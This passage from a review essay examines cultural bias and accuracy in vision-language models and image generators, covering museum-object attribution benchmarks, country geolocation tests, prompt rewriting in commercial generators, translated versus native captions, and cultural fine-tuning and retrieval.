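Yu and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers require a different kind of ability. But the specialists' coverage also falls, from at least 93% in the first two layers to between 70% and 89% in the others, so some of the difference between layers comes from how people write about art or how many topics the lists contain. The models' drop is still larger than the specialists'.

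Coverage is also a weak measure of understanding. A critique gets credit for mentioning *qiyun shengdong*, a Chinese ideal of vitality in painting, even if it never explains where the painting shows it. Yu and colleagues found that models repeatedly made this mistake, applied later conventions to earlier works, and confused Persian with Mughal miniatures. They estimate that 78% of the program's keyword matches are correct, and they describe coverage as a rough diagnostic that is unsuitable for ranking models.

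Yu and colleagues report that difficulty increases through the layers in a very similar way for every tradition, with an average correlation of 0.96. One might expect the drop to be much smaller for Western art if English text were the main cause. However, a correlation compares only the shapes of the curves, so Western art could still be easier overall. The dataset would suit a proper test of language because every critique exists in Chinese and English, but all the models in the pilot wrote in English. The pilot therefore cannot separate a model's knowledge of Chinese aesthetics from its ability to express that knowledge in English.

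### Who made the vase?

*Pothen* has clearer right answers because it checks a model's answers against museum records. Jiang and colleagues selected 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, covering ceramics, paintings, metalwork and sculpture from the Americas, Europe, East Asia and the ancient Mediterranean. Using only a photograph, a model had to give the object's title, culture, period, place of origin and maker. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks matched people's on 88% of the answers both had judged.

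The nine models included two small ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The nine got between 36.2% and 49.8% of the individual fields right, but all five fields right for only 2.1% to 7.9% of the objects. Requiring all five is a strict standard, because a museum's title for a plain object can be hard to guess. Ignoring titles raises the average share of fully correct records from 6.0% to 13.3%.

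Jiang and colleagues also gave two of the models only the museum's name and the object's title. The table compares the results as percentages.

| Field | GPT-4.1-mini, picture | GPT-4.1-mini, text only | GPT-5.4-mini, picture | GPT-5.4-mini, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 60.3 | 31.5 | 59.1 | 36.9 |
| Period | 58.9 | 26.7 | 50.3 | 32.9 |
| Place of origin | 50.8 | 36.1 | 51.1 | 38.5 |
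| Maker | 36.4 | 43.7 | 39.1 | 44.1 |

The pictures clearly helped the models identify culture, period and origin. Makers were an exception because of how the answers were marked. The museums do not know who made many of the objects, so models that almost always declined to name a maker without a picture were often marked correct for answering "unknown". For objects with a named maker, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 13.5% with the picture to 2.4% without it.

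Many of the errors matched an object's style rather than its origin. GPT-4.1-mini attributed an American celery vase to a Dutch Delftware workshop. It placed an American butter dish from 1885 in eighteenth-century France, while Qwen-VL-Max labelled the same dish Japanese and Pixtral-12B labelled it Chinese. Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly named the American maker of a stemmed dish, the Union Porcelain Works, but described the dish's culture as European.

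These errors involve objects that look alike, but the objects that models misplaced were American, and people have written more about American ceramics in English than in any other language. East Asian objects had the highest share of complete records for eight of the nine models, and European objects had the lowest for five, which is the reverse of a simple Western advantage. The comparison between regions is not exact, since the test included no East Asian sculpture and the museums may name makers more often for some regions than others. Still, English-dominated training seems unlikely to produce this pattern by itself. *Pothen* does not compare languages, so it can show that the models rely on style but not where that reliance comes from.

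### Which countries models recognize

The largest body of evidence against a uniform Western advantage comes from photographs not chosen for their cultural interest. Country211, OpenAI's dataset for testing CLIP, groups photographs by the country in their location data. Kadiyala and colleagues took 100 pictures from each of its 211 countries and territories and asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, where each was taken. The models either answered freely or chose from five countries. The four wrong options were either random or similar to the right country, usually neighbouring countries. The table gives average accuracy in percent for some regions.

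| Region | Free answer | Five options, random | Five options, similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 85.5 | 69.0 |
| East Asia | 43.6 | 83.8 | 71.6 |
| North America | 41.9 | 80.2 | 73.7 |
| South-East Asia | 41.7 | 81.7 | 67.5 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 77.5 | 57.9 |
| South America | 20.4 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 68.2 | 57.0 |
| Central America | 11.1 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
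| All regions | 27.7 | 76.1 | 63.1 |

When the models answered freely, they recognized South Asia best and did better on East and South-East Asia than on Western Europe. They gave some answers far too often, especially the United States, India and Brazil, and placed many photographs from Africa and rural South America in India.

Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that errors depend on how often a country appears in the training data. That would explain why models so often wrongly answer "India" or "Brazil", but it remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training data. They also mention that some countries may be easier to recognize by eye. A model that tends to label dusty roads "India" will also be right about most of the Indian ones, which raises its accuracy for India.

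The five-option results support the idea that the models' answering habits affect their accuracy. Central America had the lowest accuracy when the models answered freely, but when they had to choose among similar countries, they did much better on Central America than on Western Europe. They must have been able to use some of the visual evidence in the Central American pictures, even though they rarely named those countries unprompted.

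The high score for South Asia is also consistent with an effect of English. People in India publish a lot in English, so an English-language filter may keep many Indian photographs while removing those from countries where people write captions in Spanish or French. The effects of training frequency and caption language are hard to separate, as they were with filtered web data. Guessing a country is also a different task from naming what a picture shows, and the models could often rely on buildings or writing in the background.

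Kadiyala and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test with the same pictures in English, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish, and average accuracy changed by less than 2%. Spanish prompts improved accuracy for Spain but made almost no difference for Latin America, while Portuguese prompts improved it for Brazil and lowered it for Portugal. Prompt language therefore seems unlikely to have a large general effect for this task and these models. The comparison did not test the effect of different training text.

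Prompt language mattered more in a test on Polish culture. For *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,366 questions about 1,117 images. Nearly 30% of the images came from the annotators' private collections, so they could not have been in the training data. The best of the 16 models tested, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 71.45%. The models did worst on dialects and regional words, and their scores changed when the questions were in English or German instead of Polish.

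Language clearly causes some of the errors here, but not always by making the model misread the image. Open answers in the Polish test must have the right accents and, where it matters, capitals. A model that recognizes a picture of the Warsaw Uprising and answers "Powstanie Warszawskie" gets no credit, because Polish writes the name in lower case.

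## Descriptions that replace a particular object with a cultural type

A marking scheme that is too strict or too loose can misjudge how well a model has read a picture. One model described a set of nineteenth-century Chinese wall panels as landscapes "executed in ink on stone" in the tradition of China's scholar-painters. It would have received full marks on a test that required only the culture. But according to notes on the case, the landscapes were natural markings in slabs of stone, which people chose because they looked like scenery, then cut and mounted.

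In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of information that a description can keep. Instance information sets one object apart from others of its kind, and includes its layout, inscriptions, material, condition and traces of how it was made. Type information is what the object shares with the recognizable conventions of its culture. For example, an erhu's two strings and python skin are type information, while whether its neck ends in a plain curve or a carved dragon's head is instance information.

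A model that correctly identifies the erhu but describes a nonexistent dragon's head at the end of its neck has replaced the instrument in the photograph with a more picturesque one. Calling the erhu a violin is a misidentification, while leaving out the end of the neck may only mean that other details were more salient.

Type information differs from social stereotyping. For example, it is true and harmless to say that erhus have two strings. A social stereotype attributes a trait to a group of people, such as the claim that Chinese musicians have perfect technique and no feeling. The two can overlap, as when a model describes the musician's black concert dress as a silk robe.

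### Redrawing 374 museum objects

Polytropos, by some of the same researchers as *Pothen*, is designed to measure how much of an object a description captures. The researchers started with 15 models' descriptions of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, and kept only the five models whose descriptions were grammatical, coherent and complete for more than 90% of the objects. This excluded GPT-5.4, which met that standard for 73.7%, so the results come mostly from smaller and older models.

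The researchers picked 374 objects that all five had described acceptably, with about 25 for each available combination of region and type, such as East Asian ceramics. An OpenAI image generator drew a new picture from each description without access to the photograph. GPT-4.1-mini then named the object's culture from the new picture alone, and another model compared its answer with the museum's records. GPT-4.1-mini also named the culture from each original photograph. The researchers repeated these steps with the museums' own descriptions for 230 of the objects.

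The percentages below show how often GPT-4.1-mini named the recorded culture. "Lost" is the share of the 230 objects whose culture it recognized in the photograph but not in the redrawn picture, and "gained" is the reverse.

| Picture drawn from | All 374 objects | 230 objects | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description (original photograph) | 52.14 | 53.04 | – | – |
| Museum's description | not available | 52.17 | 11.74 | 10.87 |
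| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 54.81 | 52.61 | 11.74 | 11.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.55 | 54.78 | 9.13 | 10.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.88 | 54.35 | 10.00 | 11.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.75 | 57.83 | 9.57 | 14.35 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.09 | 57.83 | 10.43 | 15.22 |

Across all 374 objects, pictures drawn from the models' descriptions were placed correctly more often than the photographs, at 54.55 to 59.09% compared with 52.14%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the descriptions move objects towards what their culture typically looks like. But only the gains for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are statistically clear. Between 16 and 21% of objects changed from recognized to unrecognized or the other way round, but the researchers drew only one picture from each description, and a second picture from the same text might also have changed some of the answers.

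The comparison with curators is weaker. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models add more type information than curators do, because the models' descriptions gained the recorded culture for between 25 and 35 objects and the curators' descriptions gained it for 25. Only 13 of the 230 objects are from East Asia and 18 from the Americas, so the comparison mostly covers descriptions of European and ancient Mediterranean art.

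GPT-4.1-mini was also asked whether it recognized the specific object. It answered yes for ten of 374 photographs (2.67%) and nine of 1,821 redrawn pictures (0.49%). Its answer matched the museum's catalogue for only three of the photographs and one of the redrawn pictures. The recognition rate was lower for the redrawn pictures, as Jiang and colleagues expected, but a model that can't identify 97% of the objects from photographs is a poor test of whether a description has preserved them.

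*A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) describes a more sensitive method, in which a model answers detailed questions about the redrawn picture. This method ranks several pairs of captioning models differently from other methods, so the choice of method can change which model looks better.

The researchers also gave the descriptions to a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether it recognized the object. It answered yes for 32.61% of the museums' descriptions and 7.83 to 13.04% of the models'. The confirmed shares were much closer, at 9.57% for the museums and 4.35 to 7.39% for the models. Curators seem to point to the particular object more often, but by a few percentage points rather than twenty. GPT-6.1 Sol may also have recognized the wording of some museum texts from its training data.

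Results differed far more between regions than between describers. GPT-4.1-mini recognized the culture of 80.0% of the East Asian objects from photographs and 86.4% from redrawn pictures. For the Americas, the figures were 25.0% and 32.8%. As in *Pothen*, a bias towards the West would not predict this gap, since the museums record 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as American and one as Mexican. GPT-4.1-mini labelled one redrawn American object as European Rococo even though it had been described as American.

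### Who supplied the typical details?

No description covers every detail of a picture, so a redrawn version depends partly on how the generator fills in the rest. Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, had Gemini models describe and redraw 150 AI-generated images on varied subjects, and 99.3% of them changed substantially by a standard measure of visual similarity. Redrawing a picture from a description therefore normally loses some of the particular object, whatever culture the picture comes from.

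Image generators are also biased in how they fill in details that a description leaves out. Basu and colleagues found that an early version of Stable Diffusion produced realistic pictures of different countries, but the pictures were less varied than real photographs and often stereotyped. Polytropos used a much newer generator, which may have similar biases.

Some evidence suggests that the model describing an image matters more than the model generating it. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had models describe and redraw pictures 100 times. Their 700 runs began with very different prompts but ended in 12 groups of similar scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. When they compared four describers and four generators, the choice of describer explained 13.6% of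 the variation in how much the content shifted at each step, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. Most of the variation had other causes, though, and the runs did not test cultural objects.

In Polytropos, the museums' descriptions produced no overall gain with the same generator, which also suggests that the generator isn't the whole explanation. A more direct check would be to give the generator only a phrase such as "a Chinese vase". If the resulting pictures resembled the photographs as closely as those generated from full descriptions, the descriptions would add little beyond the type.

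Besides the photographs, the describers received catalogue information, which included the culture for 328 of the original 750 objects. A model could copy "Chinese" from the catalogue and leave the generator to draw something typically Chinese. Jiang and colleagues do not report separate results for the objects whose culture was listed.

The instructions may have encouraged the models to leave out details. They called for a short museum-style text, ranked cultural significance first and visual form last, and warned against putting minor visual details ahead of cultural meaning. They also required at least one feature specific to the object, which was a reason to include some detail, but a model that left out the pattern on a jar may simply have been following the instructions.

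GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the photographs also depended on the question. It named the right culture for 57.75% of them when asked to fill in five catalogue fields, and for 52.14% when asked for the culture alone. This 5.6-point difference is at least as large as four of the five gains that Jiang and colleagues measured. The pictures drawn from GPT-4.1-mini's own descriptions scored highest, but GPT-4.1-mini was also their judge.

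All the descriptions were in English, so the experiment doesn't isolate an effect of language. A model writing in Chinese might have described the stone panels correctly or used the same stock phrase about scholar-painters.

### Hidden rewriting in image generators

The best evidence that text can cause this kind of distortion comes from image generators. In commercial generators, a language model often rewrites the user's request first, in a step that users typically can't see or switch off. One system turned "a lawyer in Finland" into a lawyer on a Nordic street with snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag. Another placed an opposition politician in Australia with the Sydney Opera House and a koala, and a person doing sports in Egypt in front of the pyramids.

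Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited this step with a test called WORLDVIEW. It contains 280 everyday situations, such as "a living room", each written in English with no place named and in 31 combinations of language and place, such as Italian with "in Italy". The researchers submitted the resulting 8,960 prompts, in 15 languages, to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and collected the rewritten versions.

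They first measured how strongly each system marked a place, meaning how far naming the place changed the rewritten prompt:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity between the rewrites with and without the place

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland had the highest, at up to 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. When the prompt names no country, the living rooms these systems produce are therefore most like American ones. Language may account for part of the difference, because the American and British prompts stayed in English while the Finnish ones were in Finnish. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo should look different from one in Chicago.

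A second measure, flattening, shows whether a system uses the same few words for a place whatever the topic:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts where the system adds at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For Swiss and Nordic places, spread was 77 to 96%, and words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in rewrites on almost any topic. Urman and colleagues treat a stereotype as a special case of flattening, in which the narrow vocabulary also matches a familiar cliché. For example, the system added pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and mariachi for Mexico.

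Switzerland and Finland scored highest for flattening, and the United States, Germany and Romania lowest. These results don't fit a simple division between the West and everywhere else, although the study's summary emphasizes non-Western places and places where English isn't the main language. Tourist clichés may explain the scores better.

Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting affects the images by giving both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewrites to two image generators that don't rewrite prompts, Flux 2 Dev and SDXL Lightning. They did this for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, using only English prompts. A vision-language model then described the images. The figures below are the percentages of descriptions that contained each word.

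| Place and word | Flux, original | Flux, rewritten | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 40.1 | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| UK, "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5 | 16.1 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Australia, "desert" | 0.0 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Australia, "arid" | 2.6 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 11.4 |

Each generator received both versions of the same prompt, so the rewriting caused the difference, not the generator's own biases. The describing model could have invented cultural details, but Urman and colleagues found none when they checked 150 of its descriptions of other images in the study.

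Both the image generators and the prompt rewrites introduce clichés. For India, the generators produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and the rewrites added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. In the three commercial systems, a third to a half of the words most distinctive of a place in the image descriptions were also distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The image generators probably contributed many of the others.

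In a smaller test on Switzerland, the clichés seem to have come more from rewriting the prompts than from the language they were written in. Urman and colleagues compared prompts in German, French or Italian with the same prompts in English, and the differences were mostly in words with no particular link to Switzerland, such as "billboard" and "stovetop". Rewriting the English prompts introduced "fondue" and "lederhosen", although lederhosen are more Bavarian and Austrian than Swiss.

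None of this shows that a vision-language model does the same when it describes a photograph, since it has the picture to work from, while the rewriting model has only a few words and has to invent the rest. But both use a language model to turn limited information into fluent text, so the same associations could fill in whatever the image encoder leaves unclear.

### Too little culture and too much

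Critics of English-dominated models often imply that these models should pay more attention to culture, and some evidence supports this. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that image generators default to a modern, American-looking style when the prompt names no country. When a system edits an image repeatedly, the cultural details fade, while the standard automatic scores stay level or improve.

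More attention to culture can also produce caricature. *SoS* (2026) tested seven image generators with 171 cultural identities in 14 languages and found that the language of a prompt often makes the picture more stereotypical. This differs from the Swiss result, perhaps because the generators associate some languages more strongly with a particular look. If vision-language models behave similarly, asking about the concert photograph in Chinese might make a model more likely to use the word "erhu", but also more likely to mention an ancient melody or a silk robe.

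*Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing this in models that read images. It keeps the pictures the same and changes the cultural identity in the prompt, across five models and 42 countries. However, the models write stories, which are supposed to contain invented details. Asking for plain descriptions instead would be more informative. If a model's description of the musician's dress changed from black to red when the prompt mentioned China, the change could be attributed to the prompt.

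Cultural errors are easier to check in image descriptions than in generated images. People can check whether a described dragon's head is in the photograph, but they may disagree about how Finnish a generated picture of a Finnish lawyer should look. A good test would reward correct cultural details and penalize invented ones. The keyword score for art critiques in VULCA-BENCH rewards correct details but doesn't penalize invented ones.

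### When descriptions become training data

Jiang and colleagues warn that later models will learn from these descriptions and could amplify the typical forms with each reuse. Developers already train on large numbers of model-written descriptions. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, reports that using vision-language models to write new captions for web images is now standard in the industry. The developers of Qwen3-VL used a version of the older Qwen2.5-VL for this, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, includes captions by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the five describers in Polytropos.

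The amplification is less certain, because Polytropos stops after one redrawing and Hintze and colleagues did not retrain any models between rounds. They cite research on "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data lose the rarer kinds of content. But a developer who replaces only the captions keeps the original photographs, so the image encoder still receives the erhu with the plain neck even if the caption mentions a dragon's head. Training on AI-generated pictures as well would remove that safeguard.

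I think losing names may be a bigger problem than adding typical details. A model that rewrites the caption "erhu soloist, Beijing" as "a woman in a dark dress plays a traditional string instrument on a stage" describes the picture better but drops the instrument's name.

*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) identifies a similar weakness, describing model-written captions as generally correct but short on specific knowledge. The researchers trained a captioning model to combine the picture's content with its alt-text and other metadata, and used it to write captions for 100 million images. The share of captions without invented content rose from 48.3% to 77.9%. Models trained on the new captions did better overall than models trained on raw alt-text or ordinary model-written captions, so reusing model-written captions as training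 data doesn't have to make later models worse.

In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), model-written captions improved the matching of images and videos with text but lowered video classification accuracy. The researchers suspected that repetitive phrasing was the cause, so they had another language model reword the captions.

These studies measured general performance, so a loss of unusual cultural details could have gone unnoticed. Metadata can restore a missing name, but a model may still fail to describe the actual object. The model that described the stone panels as ink paintings also had catalogue information.

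## Translated captions, native captions and cultural training data as remedies

To help a model recognize an erhu, a developer can give it better captions, more photographs, or a reference text to consult when it answers. Captions look easiest to improve because software can translate them, but two of the studies discussed earlier seem to disagree about whether translation helps. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on translated web captions made models better at recognizing objects, most of all in photographs from Africa. *See It from My Perspective* argues that the short texts paired with images "likely contain little cultural knowledge", and that machine translations of them should contain even less.

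### Two directions of translation

The two studies translated in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues translated foreign captions into English, so the filter kept photographs it would otherwise have dropped. Their examples of things missing from the best English data include a kiji, the national bird of Japan, and a yalı, a traditional Turkish waterside house. Translating captions from Chinese websites could similarly add photographs of an erhu.

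Ananthram and colleagues used LLaVA's English captions translated into Chinese, so the Chinese text covered only what the English captions did. A native speaker rated 50 of the translations 3.76 out of 4 on average, so poor translation was probably not the main problem.

Both studies can therefore be right. Translating captions into English adds photographs and names that were missing, but the model still does not learn the word 二胡. Nguyen and colleagues expect that retraining only the text encoder would fix this, since the photographs are already in the training data, but they have not tested it.

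The remark about cultural knowledge is also an expectation rather than a result. Ananthram and colleagues never trained a model on image captions written by Chinese speakers, so they could not compare native captions with translated ones.

### Translated and native German captions

In *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception*, Buettner and Kovashka (2024) made that comparison for German. They used Multi30K, a set of about 31,000 photographs, each with five captions by English speakers, five by German speakers, and a professional German translation of one of the English captions. They fine-tuned copies of mCLIP, a multilingual version of CLIP, each on one kind of caption. They then tested how well each copy retrieved the right German caption for a photograph, and the right photograph for a caption, on 10,668 photographs with captions written by native speakers. The score,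 mean recall, averages how often the right match was among the top one, five and ten results.

| Captions used for fine-tuning | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5 |
| English | 26.9 |
| German, machine-translated from English | 33.4 |
| The same, plus translated paraphrases | 34.7 |
| German, professionally translated from English | 36.8 |
| German, written by German speakers | 38.4 |

Native German captions beat machine translations of English captions by 5.0 points. Professional translation closed 3.4 points of that gap, and Buettner and Kovashka attribute the remaining 1.6 to differences in what English and German speakers perceive. English captions often have "people" where German ones have "workers" or "athletes", and one German caption has "Heurigen bench", a kind found in Austrian wine taverns, where the English one has "table".

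Part of the 1.6 points may have other causes. The translators saw only the text, so they could not use the photographs to settle ambiguous words. The native training captions came from the same group of 185 people as the test captions, so a model could have learned that group's habits.

Better translation software can shrink the rest of the gap. In a later study, *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025) raised the maximum translation length from 40 tokens to 200, which improved the translations significantly. Machine-translated German then trailed native German by only 0.9 to 1.4 points, although other training settings had changed too. For Japanese, the gap was 6.2 to 6.6 points. The study had no professional Japanese translations, so it can't separate translation errors from differences in what Japanese speakers mention.

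### Rewriting captions before translating them

Buettner and colleagues wanted to narrow this gap with a fairly small number of native captions. One of their examples is an object that an English speaker calls a "lunch box" and a Japanese speaker calls a "bento box". Translating "lunch box" into Japanese gives a correct caption but not a more specific one, so they change the English caption first:

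1. They set aside 9,666 reference photographs that have captions by both English and Japanese speakers.
2. For each training photograph, they find the reference photograph with the most similar embedding.
3. They give a vision-language model, Llama 3.2, the training photograph and its English caption. They add the reference photograph's English caption and its Japanese caption, translated into English.
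4. They ask the model to make similar changes to the training caption's style, level of detail and object names, but only if the changes are true of the picture.
5. They machine-translate the new caption into Japanese. During training, the program picks at random between this version and a translation of the original.

In one case, the reference photograph shows a snowboarder. The English caption mentions only a person riding a snowboard down a snowy hill, while the Japanese one adds that the person is wearing blue clothing. For a new photograph of a skier, Llama generated the caption "A person wearing a red hat is skiing on the snow." The reference captions led it to mention clothing, and the red hat came from the new photograph.

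The table shows mean recall for this method and two simpler ones. In the last row, native captions replaced the translated ones.

| Training captions | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translations only | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| Plus paraphrases written without the picture | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Plus rewrites using the picture | 40.4 | 38.2 |
| Plus rewrites using the picture and native captions | 41.2 | 38.8 |
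| Native captions only | 44.7 | 38.8 |

The full method gained 2.7 points in Japanese and 1.4 in German. Most of this gain came from more varied captions, since rewriting captions without reference photographs gained 1.9 points in Japanese and 0.8 in German. The native captions added the remaining 0.8 and 0.6. Combining all three kinds of rewrite raised the Japanese score to 42.0, still below the result with native captions, even though training on rewrites uses at least twice as many captions.

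Buettner and colleagues also tested the cases where a model trained on native captions had succeeded and one trained on translations had failed. On the Japanese cases, the full method scored 15.1, compared with 11.9 for rewrites without native captions. Because the cases were chosen this way, the model trained on translations scores zero, and any other model would probably get a few right by luck, so the 3.2-point difference is more informative than the 15.1. The model trained on native captions scored 58.9, so the full method still lacked most of what that model had learned.

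Captions in one language may not help with another. On photographs from Crossmodal-3600, rewrites guided by Japanese captions worked best for Japanese, but unguided rewrites worked better for Chinese and Czech. Native captions are also not always more precise. The Japanese captions mention bread 2.8 times as often as the English ones, partly because they describe sandwiches with phrases like "bread with meat".

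Rewriting can also remove cultural detail. In the 2024 study, the text-only model Llama 3 shortened a description of a woman in a red bikini and a red feathered headdress to "a bikini-clad woman". Because rewriting adds no photographs, it cannot help a model trained on very few images of bento boxes or erhus. The bento box is only an illustration, as the tests did not measure culturally specific objects separately.

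### Fine-tuning on cultural facts

Fine-tuning on cultural data can give a model both photographs and names. Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, built a dataset for this from Wikidata, a free database of facts about people, places and things. They selected about 3 million entries linked to 42 countries and downloaded one to three pictures of each. They used templates to turn the facts into questions, such as "Where was this person born?", and answers. A language model then made the wording more natural and kept the subject's name out of the question, and a vision-language model discarded questions that did not fit the picture. This produced 22 million questions and answers in 39 languages.

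They used part of this data to fine-tune a model from *Pangea* (2024) that had already been trained on 6 million examples in 39 languages, so the fine-tuning mainly added cultural content rather than more languages. The table compares the model's scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERLIN | Recognizing named people, places and things | 66.0 | 81.1 |
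| XM100 | Captioning in many languages | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| M3Exam | Exam questions | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| ALM-Bench | Cultural questions | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| CVQA | Cultural questions | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| MaRVL | Judging statements about pictures | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| MaXM | General questions about pictures | 53.3 | 53.9 |

Nyandwi and colleagues report an average gain of 5.0 points, but much of it comes from MERLIN. The average gain is 3.3 points without MERLIN and 2.5 points for ALM-Bench, CVQA and MaRVL alone. The training mix also included 90,000 examples meant to improve recognition of named entities.

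Because the image encoder stayed frozen throughout, it must already have captured enough to distinguish many of the things that the model could not name before. In those cases, the model lacked a connection between the picture and the name, which new image-text pairs could supply without a new encoder.

Gains were largest where a name or fact was likely to be the answer. On ALM-Bench, accuracy on heritage rose from 64.4% to 71.8%, a relative gain of 11.5%. The relative gain was 9.2% for food but only 2.1% for religion and 0.7% for festivals. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata leaves out most social norms, dialects and implicit values. A model can learn from such data to recognize a particular temple, but probably not what visitors should do there.

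The model also improved by an average of 3.3 points on 17 languages that were not in the new data, including 11.1 points for Scots Gaelic and 0.4 for Filipino. These gains are better evidence of transfer to new languages than to new cultures, because some of the languages, such as Assamese and Gujarati, have many speakers in India, which the new data covers in other languages.

Cultural data did not make up for every other difference between models. Llama 3.2, with 11 billion parameters, scored 69.6 on CVQA without this fine-tuning, compared with 59.1 for the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.2's image-text training was in English only, according to Manea and Libovický's survey, so a model evidently doesn't need image captions in many languages to do fairly well on CVQA. But Llama 3.2 is larger than the fine-tuned model and differs from it in many other ways, so the comparison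 doesn't show that the languages used in training are unimportant.

### Concepts and continents left out of training

*CultureVLM* tests more directly whether gains reach other cultures. GPT-4o picked out 19,682 dishes, festivals, landmarks and other concrete things from 188 countries, using Wikipedia articles. The researchers downloaded five pictures of each from Google Images and kept one for testing. GPT-4o also wrote the multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on this data raised the smallest LLaVA-1.5 model's accuracy at naming the thing in a picture from 51.2% to 88.0%.

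The training data covered every concept in the test, although with different pictures, so this score mainly shows that the model can learn what it is taught. The researchers therefore also trained versions on pictures from one continent at a time. The version trained only on Asia scored 88.6% on Asian pictures and 75 to 76% on pictures from each of the other continents. If the original score of about 51% applies roughly everywhere, the gain on the other continents was about two thirds of the gain on Asia, even though the training data included no pictures from them.

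The researchers attribute this to links between cultures. That may be part of the explanation, but a model is unlikely to learn the names of many African dishes from pictures of Asia. It could instead have learned the test's format, including how GPT-4o tends to word right and wrong answers. Cutting the training data in stages to 5% lowered the scores only slightly, which also suggests that much of the improvement did not depend on learning individual concepts. Still, LLaVA improved by an average of 7% on CVQA, a benchmark written by other people, so at least some of what it learned was useful outside this test.

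### Side effects of cultural training

Training on these two datasets caused only a small loss of general ability, which developers often worry about when they fine-tune a model on specialized data. LLaVA's score on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and two larger models improved slightly. Nyandwi and colleagues' model lost 2 to 3% on general multilingual tests early in training but later rose above its original scores. To prevent forgetting, they had mixed the new data with 5.8 million examples from the model's earlier training. The training took 720 hours of processing on H100 chips, or less than four days on a machine with eight of them, which many university groups could manage.

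Stereotyping is harder to rule out. For *CultureVLM*, GPT-4o kept a concept only if it could serve as a symbol of its country, meaning it was very famous there and uncommon elsewhere. The instructions reject "traditional Chinese instruments" as too broad but mention the erhu as a specific example. GPT-4o would therefore probably accept an erhu and reject a Beijing teenager's electric guitar. A model that learns about China from such examples may get better at naming erhus but also become more inclined to expect them. The researchers' tests of accuracy and general ability would not reveal this tendency.

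Some methods create cultural data by replacing one culture's concepts with another's. Ananthram and colleagues criticize these methods for treating very different things, such as the erhu and Western drums, as interchangeable. A model trained on such a swap could represent the erhu less accurately than one that labels it a violin.

Who writes and checks the data also matters. Ten people hired through a contractor checked *CultureVLM*'s test set of 11,085 concepts from 188 countries. They could look up whether a dish had the right name, but they could not judge from experience what matters in so many countries. Wikidata depends on volunteers, and Nyandwi and colleagues found that richer countries such as Japan tend to have more entries and pictures. Captions by native speakers avoid some of these problems, but they cost more and, as with the German captions, may reflect a small group of writers.

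### Looking up the answer

A developer can give a model cultural facts when it answers a question instead of training it on them. In this approach, called retrieval, a separate program uses the photograph to find a relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The model must then be able to use that text, and *CROPE* (2024) tests this ability by supplying information about a culture-specific concept.

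*RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval with 17 models and pictures from eight countries. People judged whether English Wikipedia articles matched each picture's country, its topic and what it showed. The researchers then trained a version of CLIP on these judgements to choose articles. After training, it put a relevant article first 72% of the time, up from 61%. The models answered multiple-choice questions from CVQA with and without the retrieved text. The table shows the accuracy of some models in percent.

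| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.8 | 69.4 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 42.6 | 69.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.3 | 81.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.7 | 50.2 |

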